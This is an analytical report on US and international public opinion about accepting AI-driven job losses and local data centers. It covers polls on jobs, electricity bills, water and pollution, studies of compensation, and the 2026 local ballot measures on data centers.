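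The gains in these experiments were certain, but another study in the United States and Canada varied how likely they were. Participants read about an employer considering generative AI, with a chance of a net gain in jobs that ranged from 100% down to 30% (The Brighter Side, *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*). Support fell as that chance fell, and it fell further among women. Women were more skeptical than men only when the economic outcome was uncertain (Northeastern University, 2026).

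Outside experiments, many people doubt that the gains will come. In an April 2026 Fox News poll of voters, 56% said AI hurts job creation in the United States and 21% said it helps (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). On the national economy, 42% said it hurts and 27% said it helps. A February Economist/YouGov poll also found that more people expected AI to have a negative effect on the economy than a positive one (YouGov, 2026). For many Americans, the choice between jobs and growth is artificial because they expect AI to reduce both. Their refusal to trade jobs for growth doesn't show that they would turn down real growth to protect jobs.

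### Whose jobs people worry about

Researchers disagree about whether people judge automation by the risk to their own jobs or by its effect on society. The standard economic account assumes people act in their own interest, and it predicts that workers in threatened jobs will want limits on technology or more help from the government.

Some experiments support part of the self-interest account. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which workers watched videos of AI performing the task they did most often in their own jobs. The videos affected their support for taxes on automation and for AI regulation, but not for classic redistribution. The earlier work reviewed in the factory study is less favorable to the account. Some surveys link the risk of automation to demand for redistribution, but experiments in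 Britain and the United States that confronted people with a simulated wave of automation found no increase in that demand.

Ehret also found that the skill level of people's occupations didn't change how they reacted to unemployment risk or new jobs. In a survey of workers in four countries, *What is Work For?* (2026), British and American workers thought AI would be worse for society than for themselves. But workers who valued status most worried a lot about their own jobs and less about society.

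*AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports a March 2026 poll by Blue Rose Research, a firm that also tests which videos raise support for Democrats. Respondents again worried more about broad job losses than about losses in their own families. In the poll, 79% were concerned that young people would find fewer jobs because of AI, and 77% that AI would eliminate whole industries faster than new ones could appear, while 56% were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job to AI within a year.

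Even the 56% probably overstates personal fear of losing a job to AI. In the same poll, only 52% were concerned about losing a job in the family for any reason, including AI, so the narrower worry should not be more common. Some respondents were apparently expressing dislike of AI rather than estimating their own chances of losing a job.

For now, concern for society seems to influence people's views more than self-interest does. This may be partly because few people have lost a job to AI, and those who do may change their minds. The result on prices also complicates the comparison, because people who care about cheaper goods may be thinking of their own budget or of everyone's.

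### Does compensation buy acceptance?

Retraining was the most popular of eight policy responses in the factory experiment, ahead of measures such as a basic income, job guarantees and a tax on automation. Limits on trade and on skilled immigration were the least popular. The ranking was the same whether people had read only about drawbacks or about benefits too.

Local officials in the United States, who would have to run some of these programs, have similar views. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 of them in 2022 and another 500 in 2023. They found that 76% supported retraining, while 58% opposed a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Blue Rose found the same preference for work over money among the public. When it asked how the government should protect people from AI job losses,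 54% chose creating good jobs, 17% direct income support and 15% no intervention.

None of this shows that retraining makes job losses acceptable, because people may like retraining and still resent the layoff that made it necessary. To test whether compensation makes people more accepting, researchers would have to ask some respondents to judge a firm that cut 100 jobs and retrained the workers, and others to judge one that cut 100 jobs and did nothing. The factory study asked about policies only after people had rated the firm, so it did not test this.

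Retraining may also fail to win over the people who are most afraid of AI, because it seems to appeal most to people who were less worried to begin with. According to Northeastern University, Magistro divides the public into "complementers", who think AI will improve workers' skills and create jobs, and "substituters", who think it will replace workers. Complementers tend to favor retraining, education and social insurance. Substituters, who were the slightly larger group in the survey of 6,000 Americans and Canadians, tend to favor immigration limits and taxes on companies that replace people with machines.

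In a rare study of behavior, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 and offered them three petitions on Change.org. One supported AI and automation, one called for protecting workers, and a balanced one asked for both. About 43% said they intended to sign, but only about 3% did. In studies of hypothetical payments, people typically overstate what they would pay by a factor of two. The gap here was far larger, even though signing was free. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the one for protecting workers and 12% the one supporting AI.

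### Polls that send the bill to someone else

Respondents to the Blue Rose poll also chose which of two goals should matter more to the government. One was helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, through new jobs and basic benefits, even if that limited what American technology companies could earn. The other was giving those companies incentives to keep innovating and outcompete the rest of the world, even if they profited while eliminating American jobs. Respondents chose helping workers by 58% to 20%, with 22% unsure. People who had voted for Donald Trump chose it by 50% to 24%.

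Unlike most poll questions, this one includes a downside for each option, but technology companies bear the cost of helping workers, so a respondent could choose that option without expecting to pay anything. The follow-up question, on who should fund a program for displaced workers, had the same weakness. Its options were a tax on the companies that profit most from AI, which 49% chose, and a tax on people with more than $50 million, which 27% chose. It didn't offer higher taxes on ordinary households, so the poll doesn't show whether people would pay for the program themselves.

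In the September 2026 AP-NORC poll, adults rated protecting American workers about as highly as keeping AI under human control, according to Ortutay and Sanders. Most also called growing the economy extremely or very important, which suggests that many people want both job protection and economic growth.

### Work that people want to keep human

People can want to protect workers in general and still accept AI taking over some jobs. In a 2025 study, Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 US adults whether AI should take over particular occupations, drawn from a list of 940. People rated each one twice, once for current AI and once for AI that does the job better than humans at a lower cost. Support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58%, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*.

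Much of the resistance was therefore about quality and cost, and would presumably fade as AI improved. People supported automating cashiers and conveyor operators even before AI could do those jobs. That means many people who tell pollsters that the government must protect workers would probably accept a machine at the checkout.

People found it morally wrong to use AI in a small group of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, even assuming it would do the work better and more cheaply. This is the closest finding in the research to an unconditional refusal. But the respondents were answering a questionnaire, and few of them would have had to pay the higher price of a human therapist at the time.

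The list of forbidden jobs is also less certain than it sounds. The blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) reports 23,570 ratings, which works out to ten occupations per person and only about 25 people per occupation. That is enough to distinguish clergy from data entry clerks, but not to rank two similar jobs.

Survey answers depend heavily on the options offered. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked who should read a medical scan if AI proved more accurate than a human. Only 3% would rely on AI alone, 14% would rely on a human alone, and 81% wanted both. The 14% would give up accuracy, while the 81% would give up at most the money a hospital could save by not using a human reader.

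People are more welcoming when AI takes over only part of a job. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), American workers judged tasks from their own occupations after being asked to consider the loss of jobs and of enjoyment. They still favored automating 46.1% of the tasks. Their most common reason was that it would free up time for more valuable work, which assumes that they keep their jobs. In a survey by the AI company Anthropic, however, nearly half of the respondents wanted no AI in their own work, even for the tasks they thought AI did best, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

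### What a weaker job market has changed

More Americans now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 71% of adults in June 2026 thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 79% expected fewer jobs within ten years, up from 73% in 2025. The share rose 13 points among people aged 18 to 29 and nine points among those aged 45 to 59.

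White-collar employment weakened over the same period, which could explain the change in opinion. The jump among young adults is consistent with this, because people looking for a first job are the first to notice when companies stop hiring. But the share of young adults with at least some trust in businesses' use of AI also fell in Gallup's survey, from 30% to 20% in a year. They may have turned against AI for several reasons and become gloomier about jobs as part of that shift.

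Workers' fears of losing their jobs to AI are not a reliable measure of what it has done to employment so far. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found that American workers put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20% on average. They also compared occupations more and less exposed to the technology and found no statistically significant effect on layoffs or job postings as its use spread. A real effect could still be too small or too recent to detect.

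Opinions can also change when the job market doesn't. Battiston and colleagues showed randomly chosen respondents a fictitious politician's warning that automation and AI would mean fewer jobs and worse conditions. The warning raised the share who wanted the government to intervene by 6.7 percentage points and the share who mentioned job losses as a concern by 12.1 points. Years of similar warnings in the news could have produced the rise in the polls even without layoffs.

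National polls can't separate these influences, because AI improved, the warnings multiplied and the job market softened all at once. It would help to follow the same workers for several years, comparing those in shrinking occupations with the rest, and to ask them how many job losses they would accept for economic gains, since Pew and Gallup asked only for forecasts. Someone who has come to expect more losses might demand more in return or resign themselves to getting nothing. Magistro (2026), in *Mapping the Mindsets*, announced a two-year project with Borwein and the political scientist R. Michael Alvarez to track what Americans believe AI is doing to work.

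## Will people accept higher power bills, water use and pollution for AI?

Most people who answer polls about job losses from AI are still predicting them, while a data center's neighbors can already say how they think it will harm them. Pollsters asked Americans about data centers many times in 2026, but mostly asked whether they wanted one. Only a few polls specified what people would have to give up.

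### Support in general and support nearby

In a Gallup poll, 71% of Americans opposed a data center "in your area to support artificial intelligence, or AI, technology" (Gallup, 2026). Of all respondents, 48% were strongly opposed and 7% were strongly in favor. Gallup has asked a parallel question about nuclear power plants since 2001. Jones reports that 53% opposed a local nuclear plant in the same poll, and that this figure has never passed 63%.

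"Your area" could mean a street or a county. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) tracks opposition at three distances over 13 months. Its April 2026 figures come from the survey that also asked voters about safety rules.

| Where the data centers would go | March 2025: support / oppose | December 2025: support / oppose | April 2026: support / oppose |
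|---|---|---|---|
| Across the United States | 65% / 14% | 45% / 42% | 36% / 53% |
| In the voter's local area | 51% / 26% | 36% / 52% | 25–26% / 65% |
| On property near the voter's home | 37% / 40% | 23% / 64% | 17–18% / 73–74% |

People support data centers less the closer they are to home, but the gap is narrowing. Support for building them somewhere in the country fell by 29 points, while support for building them near home fell by about 19. Few opponents want them built near other people but not near themselves. In a poll by Climate Power (2026), an advocacy group, 8% supported AI data centers close to where people live but not near their own community, 16% supported them even near their own community, and 52% didn't want them close to where anyone lives.

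Other polls also found more opposition than support, though at different levels. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) takes its figure from an August poll for the energy news site Heatmap, which had found only a little over four in ten opposed in the fall of 2025. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found 61% opposed in June and July 2026, up from 49% in a survey that ended in March. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) reports that 46% were opposed and 26% in favor in a poll by the firm Public First. That poll's question didn't mention AI, and more than a quarter of respondents took neither side, while Gallup's four answers had no neutral one.

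Most of these opponents don't know of a data center near them. Only 8% of Americans say they know for sure that they live near one, although 38% live within five miles of one (Fortune, 2026). People with experience of living near one may be more supportive. *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) describes a January POLITICO poll in which 53% of people within a mile of a data center would support building another, compared with 31% of people 20 or more miles away. This doesn't prove that living near a data center makes people more supportive. City dwellers may mind new buildings less, and people who don't know about a nearby data center can't report their distance from it.

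The hostility may also be specific to the United States. Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026) lists Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Indonesia among the countries most in favor of building more data centers. Silicon Saxony reports that a September 2026 poll in Germany by the technology industry's association found a majority open to a data center in their own neighborhood.

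### What people object to

*How Americans view data centers' impact in various areas* reports a January 2026 Pew Research Center survey that asked 8,512 adults whether data centers were mostly good or mostly bad for five things. More people said mostly bad than mostly good for the environment (39% to 4%), home energy costs (38% to 6%) and the quality of life nearby (30% to 6%). More said mostly good than mostly bad for local jobs (25% to 15%) and local tax revenue (23% to 12%). So the public sees a trade-off of sorts, in which a place gets money and work in return for pollution and higher power bills.

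How people rank these concerns depends on how pollsters ask about them. Route Fifty's *Water, electricity remain major data center concerns, survey says* (2026) reports that the polling company Zencity had people rate the importance of each factor. In *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026), Verasight asked what would be on people's minds if someone proposed a data center nearby. Gallup let people explain their views in their own words, and Pluribus News reports the share of opponents who named utility bills.

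| Poll | Costs | Benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Zencity, share rating the factor important | Water supply 86%, electricity costs 85% | Jobs 65%, tax revenue 61% |
| Verasight, share with it on their minds | Energy or water prices 59%, environment 50% | Jobs 27%, tax revenue 27% |
| Gallup, reasons in people's own words | Among opponents: water 18%, energy use 18%, utility bills 15% | Among supporters: jobs 55%, tax revenue 13% |

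Costs ranked above benefits in both polls that gave every respondent the same list. When Climate Power asked people to choose between pairs of concerns, utility costs ranked highest. Mike Greenfield, who runs the firm that polls for Heatmap, told Pluribus News that growing opposition is "mostly about energy costs".

Stephen Ansolabehere, a Harvard political scientist, argues that electricity prices matter less to public support for data centers than local quality of life. In November 2025 he asked 1,000 Americans whether they would support a large data center in their area and how it would affect electricity prices, pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life there. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports that people who expected a data center to lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support it than people who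 expected it to raise them. About half of that link disappeared once he accounted for the other four answers. Quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other factor.

That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because judging a data center's effect on "quality of life" is close to judging the whole project. Someone who opposes a data center for any reason, including its effect on bills, will probably say it would make life worse. Still, Gallup's data also count against a purely financial explanation. Jones found no meaningful difference in opposition by income, though higher bills hurt poor households most. Opposition rose only from 65% to 73% with worry about the affordability and supply of energy, but from 52% to 78% with worry about the environment.

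Some of the opposition is to AI itself. In the ITIF poll, 42% supported and 24% opposed building more data centers for online banking, video streaming and photo storage, while 31% supported and 33% opposed building more to train AI models. University of Virginia researchers ran an experiment that compared data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people weigh the pros and cons of the other facilities, but judge data centers based on their view of the whole AI industry. Ansolabehere had concluded from an earlier survey that Americans judge data centers like any other big industrial project. Most of the rise in opposition came after his survey, so both conclusions may have been right at the time.

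The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* reported in June 2026 that 57% of likely voters would keep out a data center that came with no AI-specific rules, and 21% would allow it. With safety rules attached, opposition fell to 38% and a majority would allow the center. The institute campaigns for such rules, and the question didn't ask respondents to give up anything for them. But the 19-point drop suggests that some people oppose data centers as a way to oppose AI, which they can't otherwise vote on.

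### What a higher bill does to support

The POLITICO poll is one of the few that specify a dollar amount. Pollsters asked people who were open to a data center in or near their community whether they would still support it if their monthly energy bill rose. Support halved with a $10 increase. At $25, 39% still supported the project and 48% opposed it. At $50, almost 60% opposed it.

These respondents were the most favorable to data centers. In the same poll, 37% of adults supported a data center within three miles of home, 28% opposed it and the rest did neither. If the bill question went to roughly that 37%, then about 18% of all adults would accept an extra $10 a month and about 14% would accept $25. Plautz and Marshall cite a 2023 University of Chicago poll in which 43% of Americans would pay $10 a month to combat climate change. People may overstate what they would pay when the question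 is hypothetical, which would inflate the data center figures. Some may also have refused because they think the technology company should pay, which would lower them.

In a June 2026 survey of more than 3,200 adults, the University of Virginia asked the 2,642 who didn't support a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate, paid to all local residents, would make them say they supported one. The median answer was $10,000 overall, $25,000 among people with household incomes between $75,000 and $150,000, and $50,000 among those with higher incomes. Of those asked, 22% would accept only payments above $1 million.

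Invested at 5% a year, $10,000 yields about $42 a month, which is more than most of POLITICO's willing respondents would pay. People usually ask for more in compensation than they would pay. Because respondents could name any figure, the answers above $1 million look more like refusals than prices.

Even so, payments could win over a majority. If half of the non-supporters really would switch for $10,000, approval would rise by about 41 points, from roughly 18% to 59%. The researchers estimate that paying every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million. Amazon has pledged more than $20 billion for data centers in Pennsylvania, and a developer that spent a tenth of that in one such county could cover the payments with 12% of its budget. It is unclear whether residents would still approve once the construction noise began.

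### The missing choice experiment

A price for the whole project doesn't show which of its features people mind most. To find that out, researchers would need a conjoint experiment that varies the power bill, water use, noise, tax revenue, jobs and distance, and measures what each is worth to respondents. No published experiment seems to do all of this, but some studies cover parts of it.

*How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support* (Heering and Voeten) reports a conjoint experiment in Germany that varied features such as the operator's home country, the energy source and the electricity price. People strongly preferred German or European operators to American or Chinese ones, and this effect was large even compared with that of a substantial price increase. A German town might therefore accept a European firm's data center and refuse an American firm's,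 even if the European one meant higher electricity prices. There is little reason to expect the same ranking in Ohio, where the operator is usually American.

Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) reports that when Americans chose what sort of data center to build, water use was the critical factor, ahead of permanent jobs. Yang and Woo's *Public acceptance of data centers in South Korea* (2026) describes a survey of about 1,000 people designed to estimate the compensation residents would want. The survey also tests whether shared benefits, such as a public library or district heating from the center's waste heat, would change their minds.

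Two other kinds of research don't measure what the public would accept. *The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) sorted Reddit users' arguments against data centers and found that 43% concerned resources and 34% concerned secretive or disputed siting decisions. This helps show what opponents argue about, but people who post on Reddit aren't a representative sample of the public. *What AI Speaks for Your Community* (2025) gave its questionnaire to AI agents standing in for residents. Their answers are a model's estimates of public opinion and can't show what anyone would give up.

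### Do data centers raise electricity bills?

Two-thirds of the people in Ansolabehere's survey thought a data center would raise electricity prices, and 8% thought it would lower them. Up to 2024, data centers may have lowered prices on average.

A data center can raise or lower its neighbors' electricity bills, depending on how much the utility has to build for it, because much of a bill pays for wires, poles and power plants that cost the same however much power flows through them. In an invented example, a utility has $100 million a year in fixed costs, sells 1 billion kilowatt-hours and pays 5 cents for the fuel in each, so it must charge 15 cents. A data center then buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours. The utility has to run costlier plants, which raises the fuel cost to 5.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, and it needs new equipment that costs $15 million a year. Fixed costs now come to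 9.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the price falls to 14.7 cents. If the new equipment costs $40 million a year instead, the price rises to 16.7 cents.

Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, tried to find out which case has been more common. Comparing states with many data centers to states with few could be misleading, because developers may choose places where they expect power to stay cheap. So the researchers used an instrumental variable, something that affects electricity prices only by affecting where data centers go. They chose the length of interstate highway that federal planners drew through each state in 1947. Data centers need fiber-optic cables, which tend to follow the interstates, and the planners could not have based their routes on electricity prices in 2024. Highways also bring people and business, which could affect prices,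 so the researchers adjusted for each state's population and economic output.

They estimate that doubling data center capacity lowered residential rates by 3.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4% to 12.1%. But their equation relates the logarithms of capacity and rates, so the coefficient behind the 3.5% implies a fall of about 2.4% for a doubling, or less than $4 on a $150 monthly bill. Capacity would have to grow by a factor of about 2.7 for rates to fall by 3.5%.

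The evidence that rates fell is weaker than the evidence that they didn't rise much. The 1947 highway plan predicts the location of data centers only loosely, which makes it a weak instrument by a common rule of thumb, though the researchers used a confidence interval designed for that problem. Because the plan never changes, they couldn't adjust for every lasting difference between states, so they compared states within 16 regions. A state's highway mileage also reflects its size, which could affect the cost of a grid in ways that population and output don't capture. When the researchers followed each state over time without the instrument, the effect was close to zero. Two of the three researchers work at EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry.

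The statewide averages also can't show what happened to one utility's customers, and the data stop in 2024. Data centers used about 4.5% of American electricity that year, and EPRI projects 9% to 17% by 2030. Watten and colleagues warn that backlogged gas turbines, scarce transformers and tariffs on solar panels could reverse the effect. Data centers that are planned but never arrive could also reverse it, because other customers would be left paying for the capacity built for them.

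Data centers may already be raising power prices in some places. Plautz and Marshall describe a consultants' report that found no national increase from data centers but linked them to higher power prices in PJM, the grid that covers parts of the Midwest and the Mid-Atlantic. According to NationofChange, the Union of Concerned Scientists identified 130 transmission projects approved in the region in 2024 solely to connect private data centers. If utilities spread such costs over all their customers, households pay for them. New Jersey is in PJM, and New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Are Data Centers Raising Your Electric Bill?* (2026) answers "Mostly Not. Yet."

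Electricity prices rose 6.7% nationally in 2025, faster than inflation. That adds about $10 a month to a $150 bill, the same amount that halved support in the POLITICO poll. Data centers, repairs to old equipment and extreme weather all contributed to the rise, but households can't see the causes on their bills. So a town may reject a data center over a cost the center would not have imposed, or accept one after hearing a national average that doesn't apply to the town's own utility.

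### Water and air

*AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey, 2026) found that comparing a data center's water and electricity use with more familiar uses made little difference to opposition. Its experiment, on 2,247 registered voters in December 2025, came close to testing a claim that data center operators often make, that the public would worry less about water if it knew how much other industries use. Everyone read that a Microsoft data center in Iowa had used 11.5 million gallons of water in July 2022 while training an AI model, and about 110 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A random third also read that this much water would fill 17 Olympic swimming pools or supply seven golf courses for a month. Another third read that the electricity would run 100,000 homes. More than 60% opposed a local data center.

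The Rainey Center, a think tank, reports that support rose by a net 31 points when voters learned that modern data centers recycle their water for up to a decade. This message described a way to reduce the problem, while the one about golf courses only compared amounts of water. The gain would probably shrink in a real dispute, where voters would also hear from the other side. Water has already been the deciding issue in some cases. Clark and Halsey write that Amazon withdrew from a project in Tucson because of local concern about its cooling systems.

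In Ansolabehere's survey, 58% expected a data center to increase pollution and 8% expected it to reduce pollution. The air pollution comes mainly from the power plants that supply the center and any generators on the site, so its severity can vary greatly from town to town. A general question about "pollution" doesn't account for that variation, and none of these polls asked whether people would accept a specific amount of air pollution.

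### A pause, or a bill for the companies

Most people support a temporary ban on new data centers when polls ask about one. Two-thirds of Oregon voters backed a ban in a poll described by VanderHart (2026), and nearly three-quarters opposed tax breaks for data centers. In Bowling Green State University's *BGSU Poll* (2026) of 1,000 likely Ohio voters, taken from September 29 to October 9, 71% favored a temporary ban. These questions did not mention any loss from a ban. The ITIF poll suggested a small loss from not building by describing nearby land with no other viable use, but 49% still preferred to leave the land empty, while 33% preferred a data center.

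Support for stopping data center construction is much weaker when the alternative is increasing the electricity supply. In a Morning Consult poll reported in RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*, 45% said the country should stop building data centers to reduce demand for power, and 38% said it should keep building them and increase the supply. That 7-point margin probably reflects national opinion better than the lopsided votes for a pause.

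People agree most on who should pay. According to Route Fifty, the ITIF poll found overwhelming support for making data centers cover their full electricity costs and any new infrastructure, and for giving residents a binding vote on local projects. More people supported a permanent statewide ban than opposed it, but it was less popular than some of the other policies. AlgorithmWatch's *Summary of Data Centre Polling in Europe* (2025) describes a poll for campaigners in which European respondents gave public health the highest priority for energy during a shortage, followed by farming and homes. They gave the least weight to how much a customer was willing to pay.

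## How have towns voted on data centers?

Unlike a poll, a ballot measure can cause a town to lose a project. From January 1 to December 5, 2026, voters in American cities, towns and townships decided 49 measures related to data centers and chose the more restrictive side in 46. The exceptions were one measure in Harwood, North Dakota, and two in Clarksville, Arkansas.

### The record through November 3

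In April, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, decided by 2,710 to 1,371 to require voter approval for large tax-financing districts. In such a district, the city pays for things a development needs, such as roads and pipes, and recovers the money from the growth in property tax that the development brings. According to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, a list kept by a nonprofit encyclopedia of American elections, the rule covers any district with a starting value of at least $10 million or costs above $10 million. It applies to factories and shopping centers as well as data centers, but not to a data center that needs no such district.

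In June, about 88% of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a ban on data centers that city officials had put on the ballot. Voters elsewhere also favored limits in all four other measures decided before November.

In the November 3 elections, voters favored limits on data centers in 40 of the 41 local contests that Bonatesta (2026) counted for Ballotpedia in *Voters favored limiting data center development*.

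| What the measure would do | Contests | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centers | 5 | Ohio 3, California 1, Florida 1 | Approved |
| Ban only large ones, or all with narrow exceptions | 12 | Ohio 8, Kansas 3, Maine 1 | Approved |
| Pause development for six months | 3 | Maine | Approved |
| Put unzoned land under zoning rules | 2 | Ohio | Approved |
| Require voters' approval for certain large projects | 2 | Ohio 1, Wisconsin 1 | Approved |
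| Require financial guarantees from developers who want tax breaks | 1 | Ohio | Approved |
| Record voters' opposition (advisory) | 2 | Illinois | Approved |
| Record voters' support (advisory) | 7 | Illinois 5, New Jersey 1, Ohio 1 | Rejected |
| Rezone land for a data center | 4 | Ohio | Rejected |
| Allow data centers in a particular area | 1 | Nevada | Rejected |
| Uphold the terms of a village's talks with a developer | 1 | Ohio | Rejected |
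| Require stricter review of large projects | 1 | North Dakota | Rejected |

Voters who are unsure about a ballot measure tend to vote "no", which keeps things as they are. That habit could help explain why all 13 measures in favor of data centers failed, but it can't explain why 27 measures against them passed.

Of the 25 binding limits that voters approved, 17 were full or partial bans. Voters could only accept or reject the measure in front of them, so these results don't show that most would choose a ban over strict conditions. In the AI Policy Institute's poll on AI regulation, most people preferred standards to a ban. Conditions passed in the few places that offered them. Grove City, Ohio, for example, now requires a public vote on any development that would use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts of power or 500,000 gallons of water a day.

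### Why the totals differ

Other counts of the same election differ slightly. Miklian (2026), in the University of Oslo study *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, counted 42 questions specifically about data centers. Rogelberg (2026), in the Fortune article *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*, used Redbud Consulting's count of 45. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, added the six earlier votes to Ballotpedia's 41.

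| Count | Outcomes for limits | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Miklian | 42 of 42 | November 3 |
| Bonatesta | 40 of 41 | November 3 |
| Rogelberg, from Redbud's data | 44 of 45 | November 3 |
| McCauley | 46 of 47 | The year through November 13 |

The main difficulty in counting these votes is deciding which measures are about data centers. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* includes a measure when "the question itself is about data centers", but its examples include voter-approval requirements "written to stop a data center", so counters also have to judge a measure's purpose. Redbud and Ballotpedia counted Harwood's measure, which covered large industrial projects of any kind. Miklian can't have counted it, because every outcome on Miklian's list favored restriction and Harwood's did not.

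Even without Harwood, North Dakota, Miklian's list and Ballotpedia's still don't fully match. Ballotpedia's remaining contests cover nine states and Miklian's cover eight, so each list must contain measures that the other lacks. One of these may be the measure in Janesville, Wisconsin, which requires a public vote on any project costing more than $450 million at one named site.

Late on election night, Times Republican's *Voters across the country reject data centers* (2026) reported that 33 restrictive measures had passed or were leading. Some people may still quote this preliminary count as final.

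Voters took the restrictive side in all 42 data center votes in Miklian's paper. They approved 29 proposals to restrict data centers and rejected 13 proposals to allow or endorse them, so the abstract's statement that voters rejected all 42 proposals is imprecise. The share of voters on the restrictive side ranged from 60.1% to 88.3%, with a median of 77.2%.

These results are close to what the polls suggested, so they give no evidence that opposition to data centers shrinks when the decision is real. In Change Research's April survey, about 72% of the voters who took a side on data centers in their local area were opposed.

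### The exception in Harwood

Harwood is a town of fewer than a thousand people about ten miles from Fargo. In July 2025 its mayor, Blake Hankey, and the mayor of Fargo signed nondisclosure agreements with Applied Digital, a company that builds data centers. Residents heard about the project in August. In September the city council rezoned 320 acres of farmland for it, and work began the same month. The center will serve the software company Oracle and could eventually grow from 160 acres to 900.

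Angry residents formed a group, Voices of Harwood, and drafted an amendment to the town's charter. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, describes what it would have required before the city could approve a large development:

- an independent professional review of the technical information
- more disclosure to the public
- at least one public hearing
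- written findings backed by "substantial" evidence.

Harwood's proposed charter amendment would not have affected the data center already under construction. KFGO's *Proposed Harwood charter amendment looking to make industrial negotiations more transparent* (2026), a September report from a local radio station, presented it as a transparency measure.

Voters rejected the amendment 325 to 105. Headlines called this a vote for data centers, but Hankey, who opposed the amendment, disagrees. He points out that the amendment could have affected other businesses and says its requirements would have been too expensive for a city of Harwood's size.

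Supporters of the amendment blame the campaign against it. According to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026), the regional chamber of commerce and a coalition of residents paid for mailers urging people to vote "no". Michael Swartz, a software developer who led the effort for the amendment, also says the ballot summary made it sound more burdensome than it was, and that he would probably have voted "no" himself if he had read only the summary.

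Both accounts may be right. The amendment's text supports the mayor's claim that it went beyond data centers, and neither side argues that the town was voting on whether it wanted the data center already under construction. The vote shows that most voters didn't want to make the next large project harder, even though that project could be an expansion of the same site.

Port Washington's measure also applied to future projects of any kind, but two-thirds of its voters approved it, compared with a quarter in Harwood. Port Washington's voters gained a veto over tax money, while Harwood's would have gained hearings and reports that their small city had to organize. That difference and the "no" campaign are both possible reasons for the gap, but two towns are too few to separate their effects.

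### December's votes and Ohio's petition

On December 1, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center owned by the company Serverfarm (Platt 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*, Arkansas Advocate). The city council had passed two ordinances in July, one authorizing up to $50 billion for equipment and improvements and the other up to $5 billion for land. Residents forced a referendum by collecting 425 signatures against each.

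In deals like this, a city usually issues the bonds, owns the property on paper and leases it to the company. The company's rent repays the bonds, so residents would not normally have to. The company also makes agreed payments to the city in place of property tax, usually less than the tax would be. The $55 billion is a ceiling on borrowing, far above the project's reported cost of $6.6 billion.

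McCauley notes that this was not a direct vote on whether to build the data center. Construction was already under way. Platt (2026), in *Mixed opinions, limited information about $6.6 billion data center*, interviewed a woman who had watched workers clear a wooded hillside for it in January. Voters who were sure that the center would open anyway had a reason to vote against the bonds, because ordinary property tax would probably bring in more money. So those who approved the bonds presumably wanted the project, trusted the council's bargain or feared that the company would leave.

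In both Clarksville and Harwood, construction began before the vote, and neither ballot gave people a direct choice about the building.

Two more votes are due in December. On December 8, Hollis, Maine, will vote on a 180-day moratorium. The day after the November election, its select board lowered the minimum size the moratorium would cover from 25,000 square feet to 2,500, about the size of a large house.

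A week later, Mandan, North Dakota, will vote on a ban on data centers that use 25 megawatts or more. More than 700 residents petitioned for the ban after a developer, Stark Power, proposed a 300-megawatt center. The company promises 210 permanent jobs averaging $80,000 a year, more than 1,200 construction jobs and up to $526 million in public revenue over twenty years, according to Bismarck Source's *Mandan Voters Decide on Proposed Data Center Ban* (2026). A representative said there would be "no path forward" for the project if the ban passed.

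Mandan will therefore hold the closest thing to a vote on a specific payment for accepting a data center. The city has about 24,000 people, so the promised revenue comes to roughly $1,100 per resident per year. In the University of Virginia's survey, the median non-supporter wanted a one-time payment of $10,000, which would earn $500 a year if invested at 5%. On paper, Mandan's revenue per resident is about twice that annual return.

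The two sums are not equivalent. The revenue would go into public budgets, some of it possibly outside Mandan, while the survey's payment would go straight to residents. The $526 million figure also comes from the developer and is an upper limit. If Mandan bans the center, its voters may be turning down a large benefit, or they may not believe it would arrive. A vote against the ban would also be hard to interpret, because it would only let the company apply for approval.

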